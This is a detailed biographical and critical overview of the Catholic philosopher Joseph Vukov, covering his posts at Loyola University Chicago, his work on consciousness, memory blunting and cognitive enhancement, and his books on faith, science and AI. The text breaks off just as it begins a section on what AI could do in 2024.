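# Joseph Vukov: Catholic philosopher at Loyola University Chicago

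## What is Joseph Vukov's training, and what posts has he held?

Joseph Vukov is an associate professor of philosophy at Loyola University Chicago, a Jesuit university, and associate director of its Hank Center for the Catholic Intellectual Heritage. Readers who follow AI most likely know him from his third book, *Staying Human in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He uses Catholic tradition there to distinguish AI's human-like qualities from what makes someone human, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Vukov Published by New City Press*. He also belongs to a group of scholars who study AI under the Vatican's auspices. In May 2026 he was among the Catholic academics who commented on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter), which is about the human person and AI.

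Vukov came to AI fairly recently from three older fields, and most of his writing about it depends on them. Philosophy of mind is the study of what minds and conscious experiences are and how they relate to brains and bodies. Neuroethics covers the ethical questions that come with brain science and with drugs or devices that act on the brain. Philosophical anthropology, as Vukov uses the term, is an account of what a human being is and has little to do with the social science of anthropology.

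### Education

Vukov earned a BA in philosophy from Bethel University in 2007 and an MA in humanities from the University of Chicago in 2008. He then earned a certificate in bioethics and medical humanities from the Montefiore-Einstein Center for Bioethics in 2015 and a PhD from Fordham University, the Jesuit university in New York, in 2016. Loyola University Chicago's *The Intersection of Science and Religion* lists all four dates. The Hank Center's staff page also lists, without dates, a second BA from Bethel, in English literature and writing, and a certificate in health care ethics from Fordham.

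Vukov earned the Montefiore-Einstein certificate a year before his doctorate, so he was training in medical ethics while still a graduate student in philosophy. The work he described when he graduated drew on both fields. Interviewed for Fordham by Loizzo-Desai (2016), he pointed to treatments that make a memory more or less vivid, or remove it altogether, which researchers hoped would help people with psychological trauma. Vukov wanted to know what the limits on such treatments should be and who should set them. He thought the people consulted should include philosophers, neuroscientists, nurses and lawyers.

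Loizzo-Desai describes his field as the intersection of neuroscience and "theory of mind", which she explains as the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Loyola's profiles use the term "philosophy of mind", which fits his publications better than theory of mind, a narrower topic that belongs largely to psychology.

At Fordham, he also studied how graduate students related to the university's Jesuit mission, with funding from the Association of Catholic Colleges and Universities.

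### Posts at Loyola

Vukov joined Loyola's philosophy department in September 2016 as a tenure-track assistant professor, the American route to a permanent post. Loizzo-Desai reported that he would teach neuroethics, health care ethics and courses in the university's Jesuit core, which all undergraduates share.

Loyola's profiles do not give the year Vukov was promoted to associate professor. In July 2021 he was an assistant professor and ran the department's graduate program, according to the author's note to Vukov (2021), *Philosophy Labs*, a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions. By March 2023 he was an associate professor, the title used in *Join Clarke for “Navigating Religion and Science” on March 7*, Clarke University's notice for a lecture he gave there. The usual tenure timetable, with a decision in the sixth year, would suggest he was promoted in 2022, but that is an inference.

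The same notice calls him "soon to be" associate director of the Hank Center, so that appointment began after early March 2023. He held it before spring 2024, since an older version of Loyola University Chicago's *Joseph M. Vukov, PhD* already gives him the title and lists the AI book as forthcoming that spring.

That older profile also gives the fullest account of his ordinary duties. It lists him as an affiliate faculty member in Catholic Studies and in Psychology, in addition to his post in philosophy. He advised master's and doctoral students and taught them philosophy of mind and neuroethics. He taught undergraduates the same two subjects, as well as bioethics. The profile's heading records a leave in spring 2025.

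Loyola has given him three teaching awards. He received the Provost's Award for Excellence in Teaching Freshmen in 2019, became a Sujack Master Teacher in 2020, and won the St. Ignatius Loyola Award for Excellence in Teaching in 2025, the most recent entry in his current Loyola University Chicago profile, *Joseph M. Vukov, PhD*. In 2023, he was runner-up for a prize for mentoring undergraduate research and a top finalist for one in advising and mentoring.

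### A course shared with a biologist

Vukov has done much of his teaching on technology with Michael Burns, a Loyola biologist who studies cancer and the microbiome. Their course, Philosophy and Biology for the Future, began in autumn 2021. They teach together in the classroom, using science fiction novels to introduce moral problems that students may face in the near future.

The subject of the class changes with the technology. In 2022 it was virtual reality. Traynor describes in *Intersection of science and religion prepares students for the future* how the students put on headsets, met in a virtual world, and talked with members of an interfaith church that worships there. Vukov and Burns then had them write about whether virtual reality builds community and what it might offer people whose health keeps them from taking part in person.

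ChatGPT came out toward the end of that course, and the two professors built the next one around AI. Burns explained how developers train such a model by comparing it to natural selection, in which a favored trait becomes more common. He said ChatGPT's training had favored human-like language over accuracy. Students then asked ChatGPT whether it was proper to use it for schoolwork, and wrote a reflection on the answer. Vukov covered the ethical questions, including bias, plagiarism and what authentic creativity looks like. He also asked what AI and virtual reality mean for human dignity if human beings are bodily creatures, a question from Catholic thought that recurs in his writing. According to Traynor, most of the students had decided by the end of term that neither technology was good in itself but that both were here to stay.

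The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, gave Vukov and Burns a two-year grant of about $150,000 to develop more such courses. Vukov is the principal investigator. He and Burns have also led Loyola's Science and Religion Discussion Group.

Vukov also teaches people outside the university. Loyola University Chicago's *Joe Vukov* lists him as a co-principal investigator of the Loyola Program for Neuroscience and Society, responsible for bringing neuroethics into the project. In one after-school session, he asked young people whether someone who lived entirely in virtual reality would be missing anything, and whether surgeons who train in it miss something too. Most thought it was a fair substitute in some cases, though not as good as the real thing. They also discussed brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine. The group saw some hope in them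 for people with paralysis, but no participant would have signed up for Neuralink, Elon Musk's version. Vukov concluded that young people's trust in technology is a myth, though one session is weak evidence for such a general claim.

### Philosophy labs

Most philosophers write alone, but Vukov has spent part of his career on philosophy labs, in which a professor, graduate students and undergraduates work as a team on research they mean to publish. The structure comes from laboratories in the natural sciences. *Philosophy Labs* (Rempala, Sifferd and Vukov, 2021), an article in the journal *Teaching Philosophy*, sets out the idea. Kit Rempala was then a doctoral student at Loyola, and Katrina Sifferd a professor of philosophy at Elmhurst.

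The article starts from Positive Interdependence Theory, an account of group learning on which people learn best when each member's success depends on the others'. The three draw four rules from it:

- choose a small group of people who differ from one another
- have leaders who encourage each participant's independence
- set open-ended tasks
- balance rewards for individuals against rewards for the group

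*Philosophy Labs*, a guest post by Vukov, Rempala and Sifferd on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, explains how this works in practice. Before starting a lab, the professor breaks the research process into steps and decides which ones a student could do. Students apply for places with a cover letter and a CV. The group meets regularly and, unlike a reading group, works toward a definite goal, such as a published commentary, a book review or a funded scholarship.

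The post follows an imaginary paper. The professor picks a topic and a tentative thesis. Undergraduates read the background literature and return two weeks later with an annotated bibliography, and then a graduate student begins a draft. The professor helps when the draft runs into trouble and later polishes it. The whole lab reads it, an undergraduate spots an important objection, and the graduate student works out a reply. The paper goes to a journal in half the usual time and is, they say, at least as good as what the professor would have written alone.

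The evidence for that last part is only illustrative. The article presents two case studies of labs that its own authors ran, and in his Imperfect Cognitions post Vukov bases the claim of success on "our experience" of publications, funding and graduate school places. Neither piece compares these students with similar students who worked in some other way. The three do not want labs to replace solitary work, which they still do themselves.

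John Basl raised a different problem in a comment under the Daily Nous post. Philosophy departments hire people for work that is recognizably their own, so graduate students and postdocs who put most of their time into shared papers may hurt their chances on the job market. Scientists don't face this risk, since joint papers are normal in science. Another commenter wanted departments to give collaborative work more weight in hiring and promotion. This seems right, but no single lab can make that change. The risk is much smaller for undergraduates, since many are heading for law or medical school, where a co-authored publication can only help.

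Vukov's own list of publications includes at least eight short commentaries that follow this model, each written with two or more co-authors and published between 2020 and 2023 in the *American Journal of Bioethics* or its neuroscience companion. Their topics include consent forms, dementia, anorexia and virtual reality. Several co-authors recur, including Rempala, who worked on five of the eight. One of the last was "The Ouroboros Threat" (2023), which Vukov wrote with Burns and three others about generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in training data).

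### The Hank Center

The Joan and Bill Hank Center for the Catholic Intellectual Heritage dates from 2006. Loyola renamed it after two benefactors in April 2007. Its founding director was the theologian Michael Schuck. Its current director is Michael P. Murphy, who works on theology and literature and is listed as executive director on the center's home page.

The Hank Center focuses on Catholic thought across the disciplines, from theology and literature to science. It pays for faculty research and new courses, runs conferences and public lectures, and publishes a journal, *Nexus*. It also awards fellowships to doctoral students from across the United States who are writing dissertations on the Catholic intellectual tradition, and offers a seminar on Loyola's mission for faculty and administrators at the university's request.

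Vukov is second to Murphy in the center's leadership. The center gives his title but doesn't list his duties. His work there has included editing, with Burns, the second volume of *Nexus*, which appeared in May 2023 and carried an essay by Murphy on the digital revolution. When Leo XIV's encyclical came out on 25 May 2026, the center had scheduled an online panel for two days later, and Hank Center's *Magnificent Humanity* (2026) lists Vukov first among the five speakers.

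### Posts outside Loyola

Philosophers in Jesuit Education is a small professional association for people who teach philosophy in the Jesuit tradition. It holds an annual lecture and a session alongside the yearly meeting of the American Catholic Philosophical Association, and it publishes a newsletter on teaching. Vukov was its vice president while he was an assistant professor. *PJE Newsletter 2024* (2024) still lists him in that office, with Thomas Cavanaugh of the University of San Francisco as president. The newsletter also reports that Vukov spoke about AI at a November 2023 session in Houston on *cura personalis*, the Jesuit ideal of care for the whole person. He had become president by November 2025, when St. John's University's *Invitation to Vincentian Chair of Social Justice 2025-26 Lecture Series* (2025) introduced him by that title. Several older Loyola pages still list him as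 vice president.

Of Vukov's posts, his membership in the AI Research Group ties him most directly to the Vatican. Loyola's current profile puts the group under the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government. Another Loyola page, also titled *Joe Vukov*, puts it under the Centre for Digital Culture. Both are correct, because the Centre is part of the dicastery. *A theology of machines* (2024), a Hillsdale Collegian article on another member, the theologian Jordan Wales, explains this relationship.

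The group's origins go back to about 2018. Straus (2026), in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?*, recounts that Pope Francis had begun asking senior officials how the Church should respond to AI. He asked Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop then at the Pontifical Council for Culture (later part of the dicastery), to find out who was building AI, who was studying it and where serious ethical thinking about it was taking place. Tighe visited Notre Dame, Santa Clara and other American Catholic universities, and the group grew out of those visits. Its members are North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists. They apply Catholic thought to AI's ethical and cultural effects, and to questions such as whether an AI could be conscious, which is close to Vukov's own training. Vukov had joined by November 2025.

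The group is a network of academics who keep their university jobs, and membership does not make him a Vatican official. It is separate from the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Leo XIV set up in 2026. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV*, that commission consists of representatives of Vatican departments and academies, who share information about AI projects and policies for using AI within the Holy See. The Dicastery for Culture and Education has a seat on it.

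## What has Vukov argued about consciousness, memory and human enhancement?

In Loyola University Chicago's *Joe Vukov Interview*, from his first semester there, Vukov traced his work in philosophy of mind and neuroethics to a single interest in consciousness and whether it matters morally. He said neuroscientists had learned a great deal about the brain but had not worked out how conscious experiences arise from neural processes. He also doubted that existing ethical theories could always account for their findings. For example, he questioned whether our ideas about moral responsibility still hold given what we now know about the brains of some criminals.

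Vukov's dissertation is about what consciousness is. Most of his applied papers concern how much weight a person's conscious experience should carry in decisions about medicine or technology.

### Consciousness as a causal power

In *Consciousness Empowered*, Vukov (2016) asks what makes some mental states conscious and others not. A reader, for example, is conscious of the words on a page but usually not of the floor under one foot. Extrinsic theorists, as he calls them, think a mental state is conscious because of how it relates to other states, entities or processes. On one well-known version, a perception becomes conscious when the person has a further thought about it. Intrinsic theorists think consciousness is internal to the state itself. The extrinsic view explains how the same sensation can move in and out of awareness, while the intrinsic view fits the sense that a pain hurts in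 itself.

Vukov thinks this debate is stuck, and he tries to bypass it by appealing to causal powers, which are dispositions to act or react in certain ways. Salt, for example, has the power to dissolve in water, and we can explain its dissolving by studying when and why it manifests that power. Vukov argues that human beings likewise manifest one of their powers when they have conscious experiences.

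The salt example suggests how this could satisfy both sides. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar, so the power to dissolve belongs to the salt. But it only dissolves when it meets water, so its dissolving also depends on a relation to something else.

An old objection to explanations of this kind is that they can be empty. Molière made fun of a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that people have experiences because they have a power to have them could be just as uninformative. Explanations that appeal to solubility avoid this problem because chemists can describe what happens between the crystal and the water. Nobody can yet do the same for consciousness, as Vukov concedes in his remark about neural processes. The dissertation therefore offers a framework for a theory of consciousness, but much of the theory still has to be developed.

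Vukov has developed the framework with Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University. In *How to Power Encultured Minds*, Vukov and Lassiter (2018) applied it to cultural psychology, where researchers often describe the relation between mind and culture as "dynamic". Their case study was how infectious disease affects a population's culture and thinking. *In search of an ontology for 4E theories* (2021) extended the framework to theories that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain.

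Lassiter and Vukov (2024), in *New Ontological Foundations for Extended Minds*, then took up the most provocative of those theories. Extended mind theorists hold that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful person who relies on it. The two describe their own position, causal powers realism, as four claims:

- A power is more than a fact about what would happen if, say, someone put the salt in water.
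- Scientists can discover powers empirically.
- Powers produce their effects together with partners, as salt does with water.
- Those effects make further effects possible.

They use these claims to answer four challenges to extended mind theory, which they want to support rather than replace. The claim about partners seems especially useful against critics' frequent objection that a notebook only helps the mind from outside. If remembering is always the joint work of a power and its partners, it matters less which partners are inside the skull.

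In their other paper of that year, *Lineages and Mental Powers*, Vukov and Lassiter argue that a mental power has a lineage, a past that opens up some possibilities and constrains others. Philosophers usually tell mental powers apart by what each could bring about. Two people might both read a French newspaper with ease, one because she grew up in Lyon and the other because he studied grammar books. On this account, their different pasts help make their reading abilities different powers. If so, the account is hard to reconcile with functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, so that anything that does the same has the same state.

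### Patients on the edge of consciousness

Patients in a vegetative state have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show some awareness and have a better chance of recovery. It seems right to give them care that goes beyond what some vegetative patients receive, and the obvious reason is that they are conscious. In *When Does Consciousness Matter?* (2018), Vukov argues that this reason is not enough. His argument runs backward from policy to principle:

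1. Certain sensible and well-regarded recommendations call for better care for minimally conscious patients.
2. The patients' actual level of consciousness cannot justify those recommendations by itself.
3. Their potential for consciousness can.
4. We have some reason to follow the recommendations, so we also have some reason to treat the potential for consciousness as morally important.

Vukov says this conclusion creates pressing obligations to people with disorders of consciousness generally. These people would presumably include vegetative patients who might recover. He adds that the conclusion also complicates ethics outside the hospital, because many beings are potentially conscious.

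A critic could argue that if only potential can justify the recommendations, that is a reason to reject them. A critic could also accept them without appealing to potential, because doctors often give more treatment to patients who are likely to benefit more, and a better chance of recovery may be justification enough. The standard reply to arguments from potential, familiar from the abortion debate, is that a potential president does not yet have a president's authority. The hardest part of Vukov's argument to defend is its assumption that potential already counts for something.

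Other work on these patients challenges the argument in different ways. In *Moral Conflict in the Minimally Conscious State*, Shepherd (2016) sketches a view that only a conscious being can have subjective well-being, so a patient's actual consciousness seems to give caregivers a reason to improve that patient's well-being, though he thinks moral conflict still complicates the decision. In *The Problems With Fixating on Consciousness in Disorders of Consciousness*, Fischer and Truog reject the sharp distinction between the two diagnoses because consciousness and unconsciousness are not binary states. Their view would weaken any policy that relies on that distinction, but it also supports Vukov's suspicion that actual consciousness has been given too much moral weight. In one count by PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, Vukov's article has 11 citations, the most of any of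 his works.

Vukov had made a related argument a year earlier in *Personhood and Natural Kinds* (2017). Philosophers who follow John Locke hold that a person is an individual with some advanced cognitive capacity, which excludes human beings with severe cognitive impairments. Vukov rejects that result. On his account, a person is an individual who belongs to a natural kind that normally has such capacities, even if that individual lacks them. A critic could ask why the capacities of other members of an individual's kind should affect how anyone ought to treat that individual. Both papers hold that a person's moral claims on others do not vary with current mental performance, a point that matters a good deal to Vukov.

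### Blunting painful memories

Vukov was already thinking about memory blunting at Fordham. This kind of trauma treatment uses a drug to weaken the emotional force of a memory without erasing it. The usual candidate is propranolol, a heart medicine.

Vukov (2017), in *Enduring Questions and the Ethics of Memory Blunting*, finds neuroethicists divided into two main camps over how far to permit memory blunting, and thinks both positions have problems. The works he cites include *Beyond Therapy* (2003), in which the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that people who dull their memories would lose touch with the truth about their own lives, and work by the legal scholar Adam Kolber, who thought such worries did not justify broad restrictions. Vukov defends an alternative that is meant to keep the considerations behind each camp while avoiding its problems. Both sets of considerations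 have some appeal, since a soldier who cannot sleep has good reason to take a memory-blunting drug, but a man who has just hurt someone may have good reason to go on feeling bad about it.

Vukov also suggests in the paper that discoveries about the brain typically don't overturn traditional morality, though some neuroethicists expect them to. He thinks they more often give us new occasions to think about old questions of what it means to be human. Memory blunting is a good example, since people argued about guilt, grief and honesty with oneself long before propranolol. But one case can't establish the claim for all of neuroethics.

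In his later paper, *Rationally Navigating Subjective Preferences in Memory Modification* (2022), Vukov asks when it is rational for a person to prefer memory modification to some other intervention, rather than what society should permit. He argues that this preference is rarely rational, because memory modification is particularly poor at promoting its users' autonomy compared with the alternatives.

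The argument is comparative, so its strength depends on the alternatives available to the patient. For someone who could do well in psychotherapy, working through a memory plausibly gives more control over the outcome than a pill does. This is less plausible for someone who has tried therapy for years without success. Severe trauma also takes away autonomy, and a drug that restored some of it might be the more autonomous choice. Vukov's word "rare" allows for such patients, but whether it can cover all of them depends on how many there are.

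Propranolol and other non-invasive methods have also had limited success so far, according to *Neuromodulation and memory*, a review of the ethics of brain implants for this purpose. The implants could stimulate particular neurons far more precisely. If they work, both of Vukov's questions will be more pressing than they were for propranolol.

### Why massive cognitive enhancement is never rational

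Human enhancement is the use of drugs or technology to raise abilities beyond what health requires, rather than to treat illness. Vukov's early example, in the Loyola interview, was college students who take Ritalin to concentrate. Some ethicists compare this to drinking coffee. Others worry that it spoils the student's sense of achievement, or that the rich will get more of the drug. Vukov added a concern about identity. He said that a taller version of you would still be you, but that this is less clear for a version with cognitive capacities far beyond yours.

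In *Rationality and Cognitive Enhancement*, Vukov (2021) sets aside drugs like Ritalin and argues that it is never rational to undergo what he calls massive cognitive enhancement.

Vukov argues that a person must base the decision either on phenomenal outcomes, meaning what life after the enhancement would feel like, or on non-phenomenal outcomes, meaning everything else. He argues that the decision is irrational in both cases.

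An invented case shows how the dilemma works. A surgeon offers a woman an implant that would multiply her memory and powers of reasoning many times over, and she first tries to decide by imagining her new life. Here Vukov relies on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. Tubig and Klein explain in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* that such an experience is radically new, can't be understood without going through it, and can change a person's core values. Paul's examples include having a child.

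This is a problem for the ordinary theory of rational choice, on which the woman should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the operation has a 0.9 chance of success, she needs to multiply 0.9 by the value of living with the implant, but she doesn't know that value. It is also unclear whether the value should depend on what she cares about now or what she would care about after the operation, which may be different. Vukov concludes, with Paul, that she cannot choose rationally on this basis.

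She could instead ignore what life with the implant would be like and consider only other outcomes, such as earning more or perhaps curing a disease. Vukov replies that a choice like this ought to rest at least partly on phenomenal outcomes, because the implant would give her a whole new mental life. A rational person would consider those outcomes, but she still can't assign them a value.

Other philosophers have used Paul's idea against enhancement, both before and after Vukov, usually more cautiously. Lyreskog and McKeown, in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, suggest that a rational and informed choice to enhance oneself may be impossible in some cases. Vukov's "never" is a much stronger claim, and a critic would challenge it at several points.

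Perhaps the woman is less ignorant than the argument assumes. Tubig and Klein interviewed people at risk of dementia, all of whom had a close relative with the condition, about imaginary brain implants. Participants could usually discuss the ethics in general but had difficulty picturing themselves enhanced. This partly supports Vukov, although people may also struggle to picture a device because they know too little about it. Tubig and Klein accept that enhancement can sometimes be transformative, but they think outsiders can sometimes understand such experiences. A childless friend who lives with new parents and helps to raise the baby surely understands parenthood better than a stranger does. The first person to get the implant would have no earlier recipients to learn from, but later recipients would, so Vukov's "never" seems easier to defend for the first recipients.

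The claim about non-phenomenal outcomes is weaker still. Even if the woman should give some weight to what her life would be like, the other outcomes might matter enough to decide the question. If the implant would let her stop a plague, she could reasonably accept it without knowing how it would feel. Vukov's argument works only if no other benefit can outweigh not knowing the phenomenal outcomes, which is a strong assumption.

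The argument may also prove too much. If the woman can't compare life with the implant to life without it, she has no better basis for refusing than for accepting. And if nobody can rationally choose a transformative experience, then people who decide to have children are choosing irrationally too. Paul's answer in *Transformative Experience* (2014) is that a person can rationally choose a new life for the sake of discovering what it is like. The woman could give the same reason for accepting the implant, unless Vukov can show that enhancement is different.

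Finally, Vukov's conclusion covers only massive enhancement, but a person might reach the same point through a long series of small improvements, each easy enough to imagine from the one before. McDonald (2022), in *The Prudential Rationality of Radical Cognitive Enhancement*, argues that small enhancements serve our interests, while sufficiently large ones are likely to undermine them, partly by damaging our relationships with other people. This seems a better argument against gradual enhancement than Vukov's, because it gives a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the size of the last step. But McDonald has to predict how radical enhancement would turn out, and if Vukov's argument works, we should doubt how much anyone can know about that.

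Vukov acknowledges that the dilemma doesn't rule out choosing massive enhancement for someone else, such as one's child. He argues that this choice can be rational or moral, but not both. A parent won't have to live the new mental life and so can weigh grades and income with more detachment, but a parent who considers only those ignores what the child's life will be like for the child. In a 2020 commentary, Vukov, Meda and Khan discussed research by Dinh and colleagues, who found that people accept cognitive enhancement more readily in others than in themselves.

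### Can a drug make someone good?

Moral bioenhancement uses biomedical technology to strengthen morally desirable emotions, motives, reasoning or behavior. Some defenders think it could produce virtue, but *Why Moral Bioenhancement Cannot Reliably Produce Virtue* (Lebkuecher, Hornewer and colleagues, 2024) argues that it cannot do so reliably. Vukov is the last of the paper's five authors and had written shorter commentaries with the other four.

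They work within virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts a person's character at the center of morality. A virtuous person, they argue, must meet three conditions:

- take pleasure in doing the right thing, and do it from the right motives
- reason correctly about what a particular situation calls for
- practice the virtues intentionally and continuously

Existing technology can't reliably deliver all of this. A drug might make a man more sympathetic, but sympathy could lead him to keep lending money to a brother who gambles it away. He would still need the judgment to see that this doesn't help. Even if the drug made him behave better, taking it would not be practicing generosity. Lebkuecher and colleagues observe that moral bioenhancements tend to act directly on a passive recipient, bypassing the experience and reflection through which people acquire virtue. They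 allow that such treatments might support a person who is already trying to become better.

Four of the five, with Kit Rempala, had raised a different problem in *Bioenhanced "Virtues" May Threaten Personal Identity* (2021). They were replying to Fabiano, who proposed virtue theory as a safety framework for moral enhancement, partly because he thought that enhancing people's virtues would preserve their identity. They argued that it does not necessarily do so. If a cruel man became kind overnight, the change might be a great improvement, but his friends could reasonably wonder whether he was still the same person.

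Stephen Napier also questions whether anyone could rationally choose such a treatment. In *Moral Enhancement Is Irrational* (2023), which PhilArchive lists as citing Vukov's 2021 paper, he argues that the difficulty lies in telling whether the enhancement is reliable. We judge a way of forming beliefs by whether the beliefs it produces are true, but someone considering a moral enhancement can check the results only with their present moral judgment, which is what they hope to improve. Napier's concern is what a person can know about right and wrong, while Vukov's was what a person can know about a future experience, so a reader could accept either concern without the other.

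Wang (2025), in *Moral Bioenhancement and Virtue Ethics*, responds to a paper by Jason Eberl and Matilda Ajibola, but several of the objections also apply to Vukov and his co-authors. Wang points out that parents and religious teachers also shape children's characters from outside, often by telling them exactly what to feel. Wang asks why skipping the usual training should matter if a biomedical treatment produced stable dispositions that a person endorsed on reflection and that helped the person flourish. Wang also distinguishes treatments that only increase a feeling such as empathy from those that strengthen a person's ability to regulate such feelings and use them well. The second kind looks much more compatible with Aristotle.

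The dispute depends largely on whether intentional and continuous practice is part of what virtue is. If it is, no drug could produce virtue by itself, however good the drug, and the word "reliably" in the title is an unnecessary qualification. If practice is only the best method people have found so far, Lebkuecher and colleagues' claim is about existing technology, and better technology could make it false. Their argument is strongest on the need for judgment about particular situations, since it is hard to see how any current treatment could teach the man with the gambling brother when to say no.

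## How did Vukov's books lead from faith and science to AI?

Vukov published three books for general readers between 2022 and 2024, the first on science and Christian faith, the second on human enhancement, and the third on AI. In each, he looks for a position between two opposing camps. The question of what a human being is stays in the background of the first book and becomes the main subject of the third.

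### Conflict, independence and dialogue

*Navigating Faith and Science* (2022), which Eerdmans published, begins with intellectual humility. Koning, in *Joseph Vukov*, a review of the book, quotes his description of the humble person as "a Goldilocks of accurate self-assessment", who neither overrates nor underrates their own ability. Vukov then describes three models of how science and religion are related:

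- conflict, in which they compete to answer the same questions and one gains only when the other loses
- independence, in which they answer different questions and so cannot collide
- dialogue, in which their questions sometimes overlap and each can learn from the other

Similar models go back to Ian Barbour, a well-known writer on science and religion. Most Christian authors who use them recommend dialogue and drop the rest. Vukov also thinks dialogue is usually best, according to the book's abstract on PhilPeople, but he sees a use for all three.

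A review of *Navigating Faith and Science* on the blog Bob on Books describes several of Vukov's cases, including Big Bang cosmology. Big Bang cosmology and Christianity both hold that the universe had a beginning, so for now they agree. If physicists came to favor a theory in which the universe had always existed, there could be a real conflict, and Vukov thinks it is healthy to admit this. The conflict might be fairly narrow, because Thomas Aquinas held that even a universe without a beginning would depend on God for its existence.

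Prayer suits the independence model better. A scientist can measure what happens in a person's body during prayer, and the person can describe what the experience is like. Vukov compares this to looking at a painting up close, where the brushstrokes are visible, and then from across the room.

Doctors and theologians need to talk to each other about brain death. A ventilator can keep a heart beating after the brain has stopped working. Doctors can establish that the brain has stopped permanently, but whether the patient has died also depends on what a human being is, which no scan can show. A theologian who has a view on that question still needs doctors to explain what a body can do without a brain.

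Vukov had already worked on this problem with Charles Camosy, a Catholic ethicist. In "Double Effect Donation" (2021), which PhilPeople summarizes, they argue that a person who meets the criteria for brain death may donate vital organs even if they might still be alive. They reason that the donor foresees death but doesn't intend it, and that saving other people's lives is a serious enough reason to accept it. Some ethicists will doubt that a surgeon can take a living person's heart without intending the death. Still, the argument shows how medicine and theology can make progress in dialogue without first agreeing on when death occurs.

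Dialogue can also turn into pleasant talk that settles nothing, or lead people away from the truth, which is why Vukov doesn't always recommend it. His flexibility has a drawback, since the models make incompatible claims and a reader has to decide which one fits a given question. Humility helps with that decision but isn't enough to settle it. Koning complains that the book considers science and faith only at their best. In practice, researchers care about funding and reputation, and church leaders hate to admit mistakes. The same complaint would apply to AI, where companies with products to sell do much of the research.

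### A test for human enhancement

Camosy edits the Magenta series at New City Press, which published Vukov's next two books. The series aims to avoid the usual division between liberal and conservative, so Vukov's habit of looking for a middle way suited it.

*The Perils of Perfection* (Vukov, 2023) begins with products intended to improve people, including Neuralink's brain implants, a liter of young people's blood for $5,500, and the stimulants that students take without a prescription. In one survey Vukov cites, 35.5 percent of students at a small college had used stimulants this way. In a broader survey, the average was 6.9 percent, with higher rates at more selective schools.

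The book mainly criticizes transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings far beyond their present limits. It also discusses opponents of transhumanism whom Vukov calls modern Luddites, after the English workers who smashed machines. He thinks they are right about several of transhumanism's faults, but that hardly anyone could consistently live by their standards.

Vukov's own test, which he explained in an interview with his editor, Camosy, in *Moral transhumanism*, is whether an enhancement supports our humanity or ignores it. He defines enhancement broadly enough to include coffee and his bird-watching binoculars, so he can't object to all of it. He also accepts some more ambitious kinds, such as genetic techniques that make people more resistant to disease, or a higher IQ for a charity worker who could then find a better way to distribute resources. Accepting the higher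 IQ is consistent with his 2021 paper against massive cognitive enhancement if the increase is modest.

Attempts to live forever fail the test. Vukov's examples include Nectome, a company that wants to preserve people's memories immediately after euthanasia, and HereAfter AI, which uses AI to imitate dead relatives. A drug that added ten healthy years would be harder to classify, since much of ordinary medicine has the same aim. Vukov says only that a longer life isn't always better, and cites St. Ignatius Loyola, who prayed to be indifferent between a long life and a short one.

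Vukov has three main objections to transhumanism. People are bad at knowing their own motives, and may say they are enhancing themselves for God's glory when it is really for their own. Transhumanists also expect human beings to perfect themselves, but Christians think only God's grace can perfect them. Finally, the goals transhumanists offer, such as efficiency and long life, are, on reflection, not what people most deeply want.

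These objections rest on what Vukov calls the fallen dignity view, which holds that all human beings have equal dignity and fall short of perfection. He thinks non-Christians can accept it too. But equal dignity is a weaker objection to transhumanism than he suggests. A transhumanist can agree that everyone has the same worth and still think a higher IQ would be good for people, just as a doctor can respect the sick and the healthy equally and still try to cure the sick. Fallenness is a better reason for caution, but to determine which enhancements to refuse, Vukov needs a fuller account of the humanity that enhancement is supposed to support.

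### From virtual reality to ChatGPT

Vukov had already used AI as an example in the Camosy interview, but he wrote about virtual reality first. In 2022, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that what people encounter in virtual reality is just as real as the physical world. Vukov, Burns and four co-authors replied that year in "Extended Frameworks for Extended Reality", a short commentary listed on PhilPeople. They did not fully embrace Chalmers's thesis and focused on the ethics. Virtual reality raised the question of whether it matters that something is an imitation if the imitation is good enough, and AI would soon raise it too.

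Vukov was writing about AI, the subject of his third book, within six months of ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. By April 2023, he and Burns had written about ChatGPT for the Jesuit magazine *America*. They observed that new forms of AI seem intelligent and sometimes even human, and they discussed Blake Lemoine, whom Google had fired after he said publicly that one of its chatbots was sentient (America Magazine, 2023). Loyola University Chicago's contents list for the May 2023 volume of *Nexus* includes an interview with Lemoine and an essay by Vukov on AI and the Catholic view of human nature.

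Vukov explained the change of subject in an interview with the Catholic news site Crux, which the Catholic Herald also published as *Rise of AI is 'evangelical moment' for Catholicism* (2024). He said people were wondering how AI resembled them and how it differed from them, which they had not done with earlier technologies. This made him ask what Catholic tradition says about what makes us human. He called it an "evangelical moment" because he thought the Church had an answer that other people would want to hear.

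### The argument of *Staying Human*

Vukov (2024), in *Staying Human in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, outlines an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's essays, pictures and poems seem to lack something, even when they imitate human work successfully.
2. Many accounts of human nature can't explain why. If imitating human life is good enough, nothing should be missing.
3. Human beings are both embodied and ensouled.
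4. An algorithm is neither.
5. Any attempt by an AI to replicate human intelligence will therefore remain artificial.

Functionalism is the main rival. Functionalists define pain as whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes wincing and avoidance, so they hold that a machine with such a state would be in pain. Vukov calls his chapter on the theory "The Functionalist's Folly". It follows a chapter on Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human being.

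The third step comes from Catholic teaching. Vukov said in the Crux interview that a human being is a composite of soul and body, and that the body is an essential part of the person, more than a container for the soul. He added that the Church calls human beings rational animals but never measures anyone's worth by their intelligence, so a machine doesn't become more human by becoming more intelligent. This view also agrees with his 2017 paper on personhood.

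### What AI could do in 2024

The book's first chapter explains AI with an imaginary program that sorts photos of a puppy from photos of mountains. Vukov gives it three limits, and says ChatGPT has more or less the same ones:

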